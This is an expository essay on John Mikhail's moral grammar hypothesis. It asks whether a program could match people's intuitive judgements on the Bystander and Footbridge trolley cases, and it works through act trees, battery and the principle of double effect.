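# Can a program reproduce the human moral sense? Moral judgement as unconscious computation

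## The question and the ideas it uses

Moral grammar is a hypothesis in cognitive science, philosophy and legal theory about the moral sense, the capacity by which people judge acts right or wrong. People often make these judgements immediately and without any reasoning they can report. Supporters of the hypothesis think the moral sense rests on a system of unconscious rules, as the ability to speak a language does, and that researchers can work out these rules by studying people's judgements.

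In a 2009 chapter titled *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar at Georgetown University, asked whether someone could program a computer to make the same judgements about intentional harm and unreasonable risk that people make by intuition. Mikhail's answer was yes, if the moral sense is a computational mechanism of some sort.

For the answer to be yes, a program would have to take in a description of a case and return a verdict that the act is forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Its verdicts would have to match those of ordinary people, both on familiar cases and on cases the programmer had never thought of. A stored list of cases and answers would not be enough, because people can judge acts they have never come across, and there is no limit to how many such acts someone could describe. The only test is agreement with people, so if most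 people judge a case wrongly, a successful program will too. Mikhail's question is therefore about psychology, and a yes would leave open whether people's judgements are correct.

### Two trolley cases

Much of the discussion concerns two stories. In the first, called Bystander, a runaway trolley will kill five people on the main track unless a bystander in the train yard pulls a lever. Pulling it will send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, called Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five people, but the bystander is standing on a bridge above the track beside a very large man. If the bystander pushes the man off, the trolley will hit and kill him, and his body will stop it before it reaches the five. The wording follows *The Trolley Problem*, a set of university course notes. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem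 in 1976.

Most people judge the two cases differently, although in both the sacrifice kills one person and saves five. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) reports that a great majority would sacrifice the one person in Bystander (Cushman's "switch" case), but only a small minority would do so in Footbridge (the "push" case).

This result is awkward for a programmer because a program that counted lives would permit both acts, while one with a flat rule against killing would forbid both. To match people's judgements, the program has to take into account something about how the death comes about, in a way that also works for cases without trolleys.

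### What an unconscious computation is

Here, a process is computational when it uses rules to turn representations into other representations. A pocket calculator does this with numerals. In a mind, the representations might be of the words in a sentence, or of who did what to whom. The process is unconscious when the person cannot observe it and is aware only of its result.

Grammar is the standard example of unconscious computation. Marc Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman (2006) point out in *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* that English speakers accept "Romeo loves Juliet" and reject "Him loves her", but few can explain why. In a subtler example from the same paper, speakers can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but cannot shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Children get this right without being taught. Hauser and colleagues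 suggest that speakers follow a rule that another word must come after the shortened form, because it is too small to stand alone. This rule is too simple, because "I wonder where Joe's today" also sounds wrong, although a word follows "Joe's". Linguists have to work to find the rule behind mistakes that speakers hear immediately.

Hauser and colleagues call this kind of knowledge operative, and contrast it with expressed knowledge, which a person can put into words. A baseball fielder has operative knowledge of where to run for a fly ball. Knowing that the ball travels in a parabola is expressed knowledge, and it helps little during the game.

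They then apply the idea to acts. "John kisses Mary" and "Mary kisses John" use the same words but differ in meaning because the roles change. Similarly, people judge a mother who hits her three-year-old son for no reason differently from a three-year-old who hits his mother, though the parts are the same. A moral rule therefore needs placeholders for the agent, the intention, the action, the person acted on and the consequence, rather than particular people and deeds. Under their illustrative rule, an action is impermissible if someone intends it and it causes harm. They add that the real principle must be far more complicated. Bystander shows why, since most people permit pulling the lever even though it is an intentional act that causes a death.

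Mikhail's question covers only the moral judgements that people make by intuition. People also reach some moral judgements by conscious reasoning. As Hauser and colleagues accept, people who want an opinion about stem cell research usually ask for the details and reason their way through them.

### How close a match

Whether a program can reproduce the moral sense depends on how much of it the program has to reproduce. In *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand any system that processes information. Sorting a list illustrates how the levels differ.

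| Marr's level | Sorting a list | Judging an act |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what the system computes | Items go in jumbled and come out in order | Which verdict goes with which act |
| Algorithmic: by what representations and steps | Swapping neighbours until none is out of place, or merging short sorted lists into longer ones | For instance, working out aims and causes first and applying rules to them afterwards |
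| Implementation: in what hardware | A laptop, or a person with index cards | Brain cells, or computer chips |

The name of the top level can mislead, because "computation" ordinarily suggests the steps, which Marr put one level down. Writers also differ over what the top level includes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, equates it with the mapping from inputs to outputs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also includes what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. An ideal solution to the problem of judging acts would be a correct moral theory, but Mikhail asks only which verdicts people in fact reach, so the narrower reading suits his question better.

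Mikhail works mainly at the top level. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he follows Marr in holding that an adequate theory of moral cognition will often depend more on the problems the mind has to solve than on the brain mechanisms that solve them. At this level, a set of rules can describe what a system computes even if the system does not apply them one at a time, so the objection that brains are networks of cells and contain no written rules does not by itself refute the hypothesis. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the same point about human thought in general, arguing that explanations in terms of symbols and rules can be useful at the top level even if they turn out to be false one level down.

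Cognitive scientists call a person and a program weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same kind of internal steps. Neither term requires the same hardware. The fielder, for example, can catch a fly ball by predicting where it will land and running there, or by running so that the ball keeps rising steadily in view, without predicting anything. Both methods can bring the fielder to the same spot, so a spectator who looked only at the catches could not tell which one the fielder had used.

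Comparing a program's verdicts with people's raises the same difficulty. Suppose one program permits Bystander and forbids Footbridge because it works out whether the death is a means of saving the five, and another does so because pushing tends to come up in descriptions of crimes. On these two cases, the programs are weakly equivalent to each other and to most people. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that a researcher choosing between programs that behave alike needs indirect evidence about the states between input and output. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought the main evidence of this kind was relative complexity. If a program needs more steps for one case than for another, people should find that case harder or take longer over it. New cases also help, because programs that agree on the old cases may give different verdicts on the new ones.

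As Mikhail worded the 2009 question, a program only has to match people's judgements, so weak equivalence would be enough for a yes. Supporters of the moral grammar hypothesis have a more ambitious goal, descriptive adequacy, which means that a model produces the judgements people make and does so by principles that explain them. A program could match people's judgements and still provide very little evidence about whether its principles explain them.

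We must also decide which human answers a program should match, because what people say varies with things unrelated to the rules in their heads. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, the underlying system of rules, from performance, what the speaker actually says under the influence of memory, attention and circumstances. Hauser and colleagues give the examples of a speaker who is tired, in the middle of a lovers' quarrel, or facing a full stadium. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the philosopher John Rawls similarly sets aside moral judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He calls the rest considered judgements, the ones most likely to show the moral capacity without distortion.

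A model of competence should therefore differ from raw survey answers in some places. But this lets its author attribute any failed prediction to performance, which can protect the theory from evidence. That explanation is fair only when researchers can name the disturbing factor and show that people's answers move towards the prediction once they remove it.

### From moral sense to moral grammar

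The idea that people have a sense of right and wrong was common in eighteenth-century British philosophy. Francis Hutcheson argued in the 1720s that people approve of kindness directly, much as they see and hear things, without first working out what they stand to gain. Adam Smith compared the rules of justice with the rules of grammar in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), and Hauser and colleagues trace the idea of a moral grammar back at least to him. This gives Smith a little too much credit, because his point was that the rules of justice are exact, like those of grammar, while the rules of the other virtues are loose. He also rejected Hutcheson's special moral sense and explained moral approval by sympathy.

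The modern comparison between morality and grammar comes from section 9 of *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls suggests that one may at first think of moral theory as an attempt to describe our moral capacity. He wants the description to be a set of principles which, together with people's beliefs about the circumstances, would lead to the judgements they make, rather than a list of those judgements. He likens the task to describing the sense of grammaticality that speakers have for their native language, and cites the opening pages of Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Linguists had found that they needed theoretical constructions well beyond the rules that speakers can state. Rawls expected the same of morality, and thought that the theory might eventually need "fairly sophisticated mathematics".

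Rawls called this view of moral theory provisional. Caution is reasonable because a person who meets an attractive account of justice may revise earlier judgements to fit it, which speakers hardly ever do with grammar. Hauser and colleagues also notice that a linguist who discovers a principle of syntax goes on talking as before, whereas people who learn the principle behind their moral judgements may start to apply it on purpose, or presumably to resist it.

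At the time, psychologists such as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development through the reasons children give for their judgements. Hauser and colleagues compare this to asking a child why nobody says "Where Frank's?" and treating the child's explanation as the rule. Chomsky's linguists instead collected judgements about sentences and looked for principles that would generate them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the comparison between moral and linguistic knowledge in 1977, and the philosopher Susan Dwyer took it up again in 1999. Mikhail made it the subject of a doctoral thesis at Cornell in 2000. Hauser, then a psychologist at Harvard, and his colleagues turned it into a programme of experiments.

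### Three separate claims

People who write about moral grammar often combine three distinct claims. The first is that moral judgement is computational, meaning that the mind represents an act and applies rules to that representation to reach a verdict. The second is that some of these rules are specific to morality. The third is that the rules, or the principles from which children build them, are innate. In *Universal moral grammar* Mikhail adopts assumptions that are "mentalist, modular and nativist", which covers all three claims, though the same article describes the rules only as "possibly domain-specific". Mikhail's slides for *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017) list "computational", "unconscious" and "innate" as properties of moral judgement. Matthias Mahlmann, in a mentalist theory of ethics and law, likewise looks for principles that are specific to moral cognition and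 universal in the species.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and one of Mikhail's main opponents, denies that there is a distinctive moral faculty. He thinks moral judgements share a function but have no mechanism of their own. Someone who agrees with him can still hold that moral judgement is computational, using processes that also let people follow causes, read intentions and weigh consequences. Innateness is also a separate claim. Hauser and colleagues infer from children's faultless use of "'s" that children are born with the principle behind it. Someone could agree that children follow the rule but think they learned it from the speech around them.

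For a program to reproduce the human moral sense, only the computational claim has to be true. The programmer can supply the rules directly, so the output is the same whether people inherit those rules or learn them, and whether or not they also use them outside morality. Because the rules are unconscious, the programmer cannot get them by asking people and has to infer them from judgements. Hauser and colleagues expect each culture to set some options in the moral grammar differently, as languages do with the options in universal grammar. If they are right, a single fixed program will not match everyone, and the programmer has to decide whose judgements it should reproduce.

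## The argument that a program should be able to match human moral judgement

In the 2009 chapter, Mikhail gives three reasons for expecting that a program could match people's intuitive judgements. As premises, they run as follows:

1. If the moral sense is an unconscious computational mechanism of some sort, a programmer can write a program that returns the same verdicts.
2. If it makes sense to look for reflective equilibrium, the state in which moral principles and considered judgements agree, such a program is possible too. Looking for that state already means choosing a set of judgements, writing them down as sentences in need of explanation, and finding algorithms from which they follow.
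3. If emotions or heuristics (mental rules of thumb) produce moral judgements, people must still appraise a case before either can operate. That appraisal does essentially the same work as a moral grammar, so theories of these kinds need the same sort of program.

Any one of the three would be enough to conclude that a program should be able to match human moral judgement. So someone who doubts that the moral sense computes anything may still have to accept that conclusion because of their beliefs about moral philosophy or emotion.

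### A computational moral sense

A general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure that consists of definite steps performed on representations, given enough time and memory. If the moral sense is such a procedure, some program will produce the same verdicts. This part of premise 1 is hard to dispute, but it does not provide a method for finding the program.

The premise may also prove very little, because computers can simulate almost anything that behaves regularly. Astronomers predict eclipses with programs, even though the moon does not calculate its orbit. A program could likewise match moral judgements even if the moral sense were not computational, so its success would not confirm the "if" part of the premise. A positive answer to Mikhail's question would mean more if the program's rules were few enough to write down and check.

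In *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, the philosopher Florian Demont (2013) argues that premise 1 fails because of the halting problem. No general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Demont says that a rational person who understands a case can be expected to reach a definite judgement about it, so people know more about their own moral judgements than a computational theory can capture. But the halting problem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and programmers can often prove that a particular program stops. A program that labels each part of a finite description and then checks a fixed list of rules will certainly stop. It is also doubtful that people always reach a definite judgement.

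Another objection is that nobody can follow a rule unconsciously. In *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, Mahlmann attributes this view to Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson, who write on law and neuroscience, and traces it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's account of rules. If they are right, "moral grammar" is a misleading name for what happens in the brain. But that would not stop a program from matching human moral judgement, just as a calculator adds correctly whether or not it follows the rules of arithmetic in their sense.

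### Reflective equilibrium as a programming task

A philosopher might start with most people's judgements about Bystander and Footbridge. Neither counting lives nor a flat rule against killing produces both judgements, so the philosopher looks for other principles that do, then tests them on another case. A programmer does much the same when testing code against a list of expected outputs, but must also define words such as "reasonable", which the philosopher can leave for readers to interpret.

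The philosopher, unlike Mikhail's programmer, can also give up one of the judgements. Someone who becomes convinced that only the number of deaths matters may decide that pushing the man is right. The principles will then agree with the revised judgements, but those may be very different from the ones people already make by intuition. Premise 2 therefore supports Mikhail's conclusion only if the researcher leaves the judgements unchanged, except to correct errors such as a misreading of the story.

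The search could also fail. Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who defends moral particularism, denies that there are any moral principles and thinks people judge case by case, so he would reject the "if" part of premise 2.

Theorists can protect a theory from evidence by blaming answers that don't fit it on performance. Demont sees the same danger in how they choose considered judgements. Mikhail counts a judgement as considered when the theorist believes that it reflects the underlying competence, but the psychologists who choose these data also build the theory.

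Mahlmann's defence of considered judgements offers a partial answer. Researchers can exclude the effects of alcohol on vision and of loud techno music on mathematics without a theory of vision or arithmetic. They can also exclude moral judgements that rest on self-interest or factual mistakes before seeing the model's predictions. Mahlmann also recommends artificial cases with as little political and cultural content as possible, and rejects opinions about abortion as a way of studying the moral faculty. These restrictions remove many of the questions on which people disagree most, so a program that does well on the remaining cases has passed an easier test.

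### What theories of emotion and heuristics need

If people condemn the push in Footbridge because it horrifies them, they must first have understood that one man is sending another to his death, since pushing a heavy crate instead would not horrify them. Anyone who explains the judgement this way has to identify which features of a case cause the horror, and a programmer could then write those features into the program. Explanations based on heuristics raise the same issue, because a person cannot apply the rule of thumb "don't use people as a means" without working out what the means were.

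The weak point of premise 3 is the claim that the appraisal does essentially what a moral grammar does. An automatic emotional reaction to one person using bodily force on another would distinguish Bystander from Footbridge without any analysis of aims and side effects. Only experiments can show which appraisal people make.

The appraisal may not determine the verdict either. In *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, Miklós Kürthy (2019) quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who observes that psychopaths lack moral sensitivity but can recognise that one person is deliberately hurting another. Prinz thinks that other mental systems describe the action, and that the distinctively moral part of the judgement is the attitude that the action is wrong. A programmer who agreed with him would have to write a second component to turn those descriptions into verdicts the way ordinary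 people's attitudes do. Premise 3 therefore shows only that Mikhail's rivals need some model of appraisal, not necessarily his.

### The argument for a moral grammar

The three premises leave open what the program would look like. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail argues more specifically that people must be applying general rules when they judge new cases. They have met only a finite number of cases, yet they can judge an unlimited variety of acts and omissions, most of them unfamiliar, and their judgements are often stable and predictable.

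David Hume used similar reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He thought that the number of our duties is "in a manner, infinite", so it is absurd to suppose that nature gave us a separate instinct for each. He concluded that we should look for a few general principles behind them. A short list of commands would not be enough, however. Mikhail's *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008) argues that even young children's moral competence is considerably more complex than a series of imperatives such as "share your toys".

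Kürthy accepts that people must have principles, but thinks the comparison with grammar is wrong in two ways. A sentence sounds ungrammatical when the listener fails to analyse it, whereas an act seems forbidden when the analysis succeeds, because its purpose was to reach a verdict. The more important difference is that rules of grammar create endlessly many new sentences, by putting phrases inside other phrases, as in "the aardvark that solved my homework ate my breakfast", while moral rules do not create new acts. People can already think of endlessly many acts, because one act can be part of another, as taking the coffee out of the fridge is part of making coffee. Moral rules only have to evaluate what this other ability produces. Mikhail conceded in 2017 that language may be an infinite combinatorial system in a way that morality is not.

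If Kürthy is right, the moral rules may be the easier part of the program. Kürthy illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory: people permit an act if it increases overall happiness and otherwise forbid it. *Linguistics and moral theory* (Harman and Preston-Roedder 2010) uses the same theory. It doesn't describe people accurately, but its moral rule takes up one line, and nearly all the work is in converting a description of events into amounts of happiness. Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, similarly expected that nobody could put morality into a flexible machine without first learning more about how brains compose and manipulate structured thoughts. Nobody has worked out how brains do this, but language models can now give verdicts on cases described in ordinary prose, which makes Greene's claim less certain.

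Mikhail also bases an argument about this conversion on what the stories leave out. Footbridge describes a push, a collision and a trolley that stops, but it does not state that the man refused consent, that his death is bad, or what the bystander intended. If the verdict depends on such things, the reader's mind must have added them. In Demont's summary of the steps Mikhail proposes, the mind picks out the relevant descriptions of the act, puts the events in order of time, and works out which caused which. It then marks the death as a bad effect and the rescue as a good one. Without evidence to the contrary, it assumes the agent aimed at the good effect and the bad one was a side effect. Finally, it checks for legal wrongs such as battery, which in Mikhail's definition includes touching someone without their actual or presumed consent.

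This is a good argument against any theory that derives a verdict directly from the words of a story. It is weaker as an argument for a distinctively moral system, because readers infer causes and motives in every kind of story. It also assumes that the verdict depends on properties the story doesn't state. If people simply disliked pushing, they could judge Footbridge while inferring little beyond the description.

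### Doing without principles

Noel Martin (2012) points out in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that the argument for a moral grammar is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the alternatives are. One alternative is that people store examples and judge a new case by its resemblance to old ones. But Footbridge resembles Bystander because both involve a trolley and five people in danger, and it resembles an ordinary murder because one person attacks another. The theory therefore needs a way to determine which resemblances count, and whatever determines that functions as a general rule.

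Artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, are a more serious alternative. A network can learn from examples and then judge new cases without being given any principles. It applies the same connections to every input, so it has a general method, but that method need not be a set of rules that anyone could state. The argument from new cases therefore shows only that people have some general way of reaching verdicts, which is less than Mikhail wants. Principles might still accurately summarise what a network does.

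Some critics think that moral principles only summarise people's intuitive judgements. According to Greene, the judgements come first, and the principle of double effect, which forbids some harms as means while permitting them as side effects, summarises them imperfectly. The philosopher Shaun Nichols suggests that people who seem to use double effect are combining a rule against killing with an ordinary ability to work out which action has the best results. Kürthy replies that this explains only one group of cases, and that the rule against killing itself looks like a moral principle.

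The cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard objects that principles always have exceptions and that people can invent new principles for any situation. If a river can be crossed only by canoe, for instance, someone may say that canoe owners have a duty to carry travellers. Baumard proposes that people instead apply a single logic of fairness to the burdens and benefits for everyone involved. Kürthy points out that this logic is itself a very general principle.

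In 2013 the philosopher Aaron Zimmerman made an argument close to Baumard's in a symposium on Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). The other commentaries came from the philosopher David Enoch and from Emmanuel Chemla, Paul Egré and Philippe Schlenker, who work on language and cognition. Mikhail answered all three commentaries at length in *Jerusalem Review Symposium on Elements* (2013), and Kürthy cites this reply among the reasons for rejecting Nichols's account.

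Martin's own objection is that moral judgements differ between men and women and favour the young, relatives and members of one's own group, and that Mikhail's model does not explain these patterns. Martin concludes that the model either has the wrong rules or is the wrong kind of model. The first possibility would worry a programmer much less than Mikhail, because a program can take age and kinship as inputs. If the second is true, a different kind of program might still work, since someone could try to program Nichols's two systems or Baumard's logic of fairness.

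### How far morality resembles language

In 2007 the cognitive scientists Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob set out several ways in which moral judgement differs from language, three of which Kürthy discusses. A speaker can turn a thought into a sentence and a listener can recover the thought from it, but nobody who hears only the verdict "wrong" can work out that Luca ate the brown cow. People process the syntax of a sentence without drawing on their general beliefs, but they cannot judge fracking sensibly unless they know what it is and what damage it does. Rules of syntax apply only to language, but people can use the distinction between means and side effects outside morality. For example, making yourself look stupid in order to become famous is different from expecting to look stupid on the way to fame.

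In 2008 Dwyer and Hauser published a reply whose title accuses Dupoux and Jacob of "throwing out the baby, the bathwater and the bathtub". Kürthy's reply is mainly about fracking. Other parts of the mind could use what a person knows about drilling to work out who suffers harm, and pass only that result to the moral rules. The rules themselves would then need very little information. This saves the hypothesis, but a program able to judge any case would still need a great deal of general knowledge.

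Supporters of the comparison between morality and language sometimes defend a weaker version of it. Replying to Prinz and the philosopher Ron Mallon, Hauser and colleagues compared their project with the minimalist programme in linguistics, which they described as a set of questions that allows plenty of flexibility. Mallon had already agreed in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* that even a weak analogy could be an important guide to research.

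A theory that is too flexible is hard to test. In *Moral Innatism and Legal Theory*, Carlos Montemayor quotes a complaint from the psychologist Michael Waldmann's 2006 review of Hauser's book *Moral Minds*. When cultures agree, Hauser treats the agreement as evidence of universal rules, and when they differ, he says they have set the options in the grammar differently. He never says exactly what the rules and options are. *Moral Nativism* (2017) also finds little evidence that moral judgements follow this model from linguistics. A working program would at least answer Waldmann's complaint, because its author has to specify every rule and option before running it.

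The comparison may also make the moral sense look more unified than it is. Greene, in *The rise of moral cognition*, compares morality with vehicles. Motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles only because of their function, and a motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawnmower than a sailboat. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley similarly argue that judgements about harm, fairness, authority and purity share no feature that makes them all moral, so results about harm may not carry over to the rest. Mikhail's question was about harm and risk, so a program that handled only those would be enough to answer it, but it is more doubtful that such a program would reproduce the human moral sense as a whole. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues in *Moral nativism* that theories of an innate moral module also lack a plausible account of explicit moral judgement, the kind that people state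 and argue about.

### Matching judgements and justifying them

In his larger theory, Mikhail tries to address which moral principles are justified. Demont quotes Mikhail's reading of Rawls, on which a principle gains some provisional justification if it helps explain how people acquire their moral sense. It gains more if rational choice theory shows that people would adopt it.

Demont objects that a computational theory of how people judge does not establish what they ought to do. It can identify the intuitions people have, but we can still ask whether those intuitions are good or bad. Reflective equilibrium doesn't help, because any "ought" in the principles was already in the judgements. Demont then asks where the mind gets a concept such as battery. If the concept is innate, Demont thinks the theory is unfalsifiable, because its supporters can always dismiss contrary data as unsuitable.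 If people learn it, the theory can no longer explain moral judgement purely by what is inside the head.

The first half of this dilemma repeats the worry about choosing data and has the same partial answer. The second half is weak, because people learn the vocabulary of their language and it is still in their heads. But Demont is right about the "ought". When a program returns "forbidden" for Footbridge, it correctly predicts what most people will say, but this gives nobody a reason to agree with them.

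Demont also complains that the assumption of good intentions turns wrongdoers into people with defective instincts, who would need treatment rather than punishment. This seems to misread the assumption, which concerns how an observer interprets someone whose motives are unknown. The observer can drop it on learning that the person meant harm.

A program could match a society's moral judgements even when those judgements are unjustified. Mahlmann notes that people have disputed whether women are fully human and whether basic rights belong only to those of noble birth. A program that matched the judgements of a society that denied women basic rights would also deny women those rights. Excluding hesitant or self-interested answers would not necessarily prevent this, because many people may have held such views calmly and sincerely.

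Some philosophers think that matching people's moral judgements helps to justify a moral theory. Philipp Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, defends W. D. Ross's view that moral theory should reflect the convictions of mature moral agents. For Schwind, a theory is more plausible if it agrees with people's considered judgements, so Mikhail's results partly support Ross. Peter Singer, whom Montemayor quotes, is much more suspicious of intuitions. He wants to separate the moral judgements that have a rational basis from those we owe to our evolutionary and cultural history, and admits that it is hard even to say what a rational basis would be.

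## A formal model of judgements about intentional harm

Mikhail also set out the rules that such a program might use. The 2009 chapter outlines them, and *Elements of moral cognition* (Mikhail, 2011) defines the main terms formally. The model is not software, but a reader can apply it by hand to a short story and soon see which steps are mechanical and which depend on the reader's own understanding.

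*Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (2011), the book chapter that contains the model, quotes the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who admired Roman lawyers because "they calculate with their notions". In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail supposes that ordinary people are intuitive lawyers who do something similar. They start with a described case. Conversion rules turn it into a structural description, which Mikhail draws as an act tree showing the parts of the act and how they are related. Deontic rules, which concern what is forbidden, permissible or obligatory, then apply to the tree and yield a verdict.

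### The parts of an act tree

Each entry in a tree is an act by a particular person at a particular time, such as the bystander's throwing the switch at t(0). One short episode can contain many entries. In Bystander, one person throws a switch, turns a trolley, saves five people and causes the trolley to hit a man, all with one arm movement.

In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), the philosopher Alvin Goldman described how such acts are connected. A chess player moves the queen by moving a hand, and checkmates an opponent by moving the queen. In Goldman's terms, moving the hand generates moving the queen, which generates the checkmate. Moving the hand is a basic act, because the player doesn't do it by doing anything else. Other philosophers, notably Donald Davidson, would say the player performed only one act with several descriptions. The model works either way, since a program needs a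 separate entry for each description.

Mikhail uses two versions of Goldman's relation, which come to this in ordinary language:

- One act K-generates another when the agent does the second by doing the first, and knows that this will be the result.
- One act I-generates another when the agent does the first in order to do the second.

K stands for knowledge and I for intention, and in both K-generation and I-generation the generated act cannot come before the act that generates it. Suppose the chess player knows that losing will upset her opponent but does not want to upset him. Moving the queen then I-generates the checkmate and K-generates the upset. It is true that she moved the queen in order to checkmate him, but false that she moved it in order to upset him.

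In the trolley stories the outcomes are certain, so the bystander also knows about everything they do on purpose. This makes the tree easy to draw. The acts the bystander I-generates form the trunk, with the means at the bottom and the end at the top. Anything the bystander K-generates but does not I-generate is a side effect and goes on a branch. *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* lists areas of law in which lawyers commonly separate means, end and side effects in the same way, including the laws of war, physician-assisted suicide and the taxation of charitable gifts.

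Mikhail's trees are a little less strict than Goldman's, which leave out successive steps. In Footbridge, for example, the bystander takes hold of the man and then throws him, and Mikhail puts both acts on the trunk.

### From the story to the tree

The conversion rules recover five kinds of information in a fixed order. Footbridge is the harder of the two cases, so it is better to try it first.

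The reader first picks out the events in the story and puts them in order of time, with t(0) marking the act that the question is about. Here the push is at t(0), followed by the collision, and then the trolley stops.

The next step is to identify causes. Many verbs imply causation, since to kill someone is to cause that person to die, and to stop a trolley is to cause it to cease moving. Making these causes explicit gives a chain in which the push causes the man to fall onto the track, his presence there causes the trolley to hit him, and the collision causes the trolley to stop before it reaches the five people.

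The reader then marks effects as good or bad, counting a death or an injury as bad and preventing one as good.

The fourth step is to work out what the bystander intends. Without evidence of a bad motive, the reader presumes that the bystander's end is to save the five. Everything on the causal path from the push to the rescue, including the collision, is a means to that end, and everything off the path is a side effect.

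Finally, the reader completes the tree by adding legal labels next to the events they describe. Harmful contact that the other person has not agreed to is a battery, and causing a death is a homicide.

### The deontic rules

According to *Universal moral grammar*, two rules are enough to explain a very large class of trolley cases. One is the prohibition of intentional battery, which forbids purposely or knowingly causing harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not consented. The prohibition of homicide similarly forbids purposely or knowingly causing someone's death.

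The other rule, the principle of double effect, can justify an otherwise prohibited act under four conditions. The agent must not intend the prohibited act itself, as a means or as an end. The agent must intend the good effects and not the bad ones. The good effects must outweigh the bad, and there must be no morally better alternative.

Most acts are not batteries, so the full model needs further principles. Mikhail adds a principle of natural liberty, which permits anything that no rule forbids. Without it, the program could not judge acts such as whistling. He also adds a rescue principle, which forbids people to stand by when they could easily prevent a death or serious injury without endangering themselves or breaking a more basic rule. The common law generally imposes no such duty towards strangers, so here Mikhail follows ordinary morality.

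To run the rules by hand, take the finished tree and go through these steps:

1. Look for batteries and homicides anywhere in the tree. If there are none, go to step 4.
2. For each one, check whether a defence such as consent applies, and then whether the act meets all four conditions of double effect.
3. If any battery or homicide remains unjustified, the act is forbidden.
4. Otherwise the act is permissible, by natural liberty.
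5. If the rescue principle forbids leaving the act undone, it is also obligatory.

### Footbridge and Bystander, event by event

Mikhail's slides include trees for both cases. In the time labels, the letters m, n, o and p stand for intervals of no particular length. So t(−m) is some time before the act in question, and t(+n+o) is later than t(+n). This is the tree for Footbridge, with the events in order:

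| Time | What the bystander does | Legal label | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| t(−m) | Touches the man | Battery | Means |
| t(0) | Throws the man | Battery | Means |
| t(+n) | Causes the trolley to hit the man | Battery | Means |
| t(+n+o) | Prevents the trolley from killing the five | None | End |
| t(+n+p) | Causes the man's death | Homicide | Side effect |

The tree contains three batteries, all before the rescue. They are on the trunk because the bystander grabs the man in order to throw him, throws him in order to get him hit, and wants him hit in order to stop the trolley. The act therefore fails the first condition of double effect, and the verdict is "forbidden" even though five lives outweigh one.

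The homicide is on a branch because the five are safe once the man's body has stopped the trolley, whether or not he survives. In the model, the bystander uses the collision to save the five, although many people would explain their verdict by saying that the bystander uses the man's death.

In Bystander the order changes:

| Time | What the bystander does | Legal label | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
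| t(0) | Throws the switch | None | Means |
| t(+n) | Turns the trolley | None | Means |
| t(+n) | Prevents the trolley from killing the five | None | End |
| t(+n+o) | Causes the trolley to hit the man | Battery | Side effect |
| t(+n+o+p) | Causes the man's death | Homicide | Side effect |

Turning the trolley and saving the five happen at the same time, because the five are out of danger as soon as the trolley leaves the main track. The trolley hits the man later, after the bystander has achieved this end, so the collision cannot be a means to it.

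The battery and the homicide still need a justification, since the bystander knows that both will happen. They meet the first two conditions of double effect because the bystander intends neither. Five lives outweigh one, and the bystander has no better option, so pulling the lever is permissible.

Step 5 causes a difficulty. If double effect permits pulling the lever, the bystander can save five people at no personal risk and without doing anything forbidden. Leaving the lever alone then looks like a breach of the rescue principle, which would make pulling it obligatory. A programmer who wants pulling it to be only permissible could widen the exception, so that nobody has a duty to carry out a rescue that involves battery, even when the battery is justified. The right wording depends on whether people think the bystander must pull the lever or only that they may.

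The rules also apply to cases that were not used in writing them. If the main track holds an expensive machine instead of five people, turning the trolley onto the man is forbidden, because saving a machine does not outweigh a death. It is also forbidden for the bystander to pull a distant lever that drops the man onto the track through a trapdoor. The bystander neither touches nor throws him, but the collision is still a means. If people object mainly to bodily force, they should be more lenient about the trapdoor than about throwing him, so the case is useful for an experiment.

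### Battery and its defences

Both derivations depend on what counts as a battery. Mikhail's fullest treatment is *Any Animal Whatever* (2014), an article in the journal *Ethics* that Mikhail (2013) had earlier circulated as a draft. It takes its definition from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. In the second edition of the *Restatement*, from 1965, harmful battery has three elements:

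Harmful battery = [act, intent to cause harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact]

The act is only the voluntary movement of the body, not its results. When someone shoots another person, the act is over before the bullet arrives. An omission is not an act in this sense, so a bystander who leaves the lever alone and lets the trolley hit the five people does not commit a battery against them.

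Contact covers much more than touching someone directly. It includes knocking a cup out of someone's hand, kicking the horse they are riding, and steering a trolley into them. It also includes pulling away a chair just as an elderly woman is about to sit on it, although nothing touches her except the ground. Both trolley cases therefore contain a harmful battery, and the prohibition of battery cannot distinguish them without the principle of double effect.

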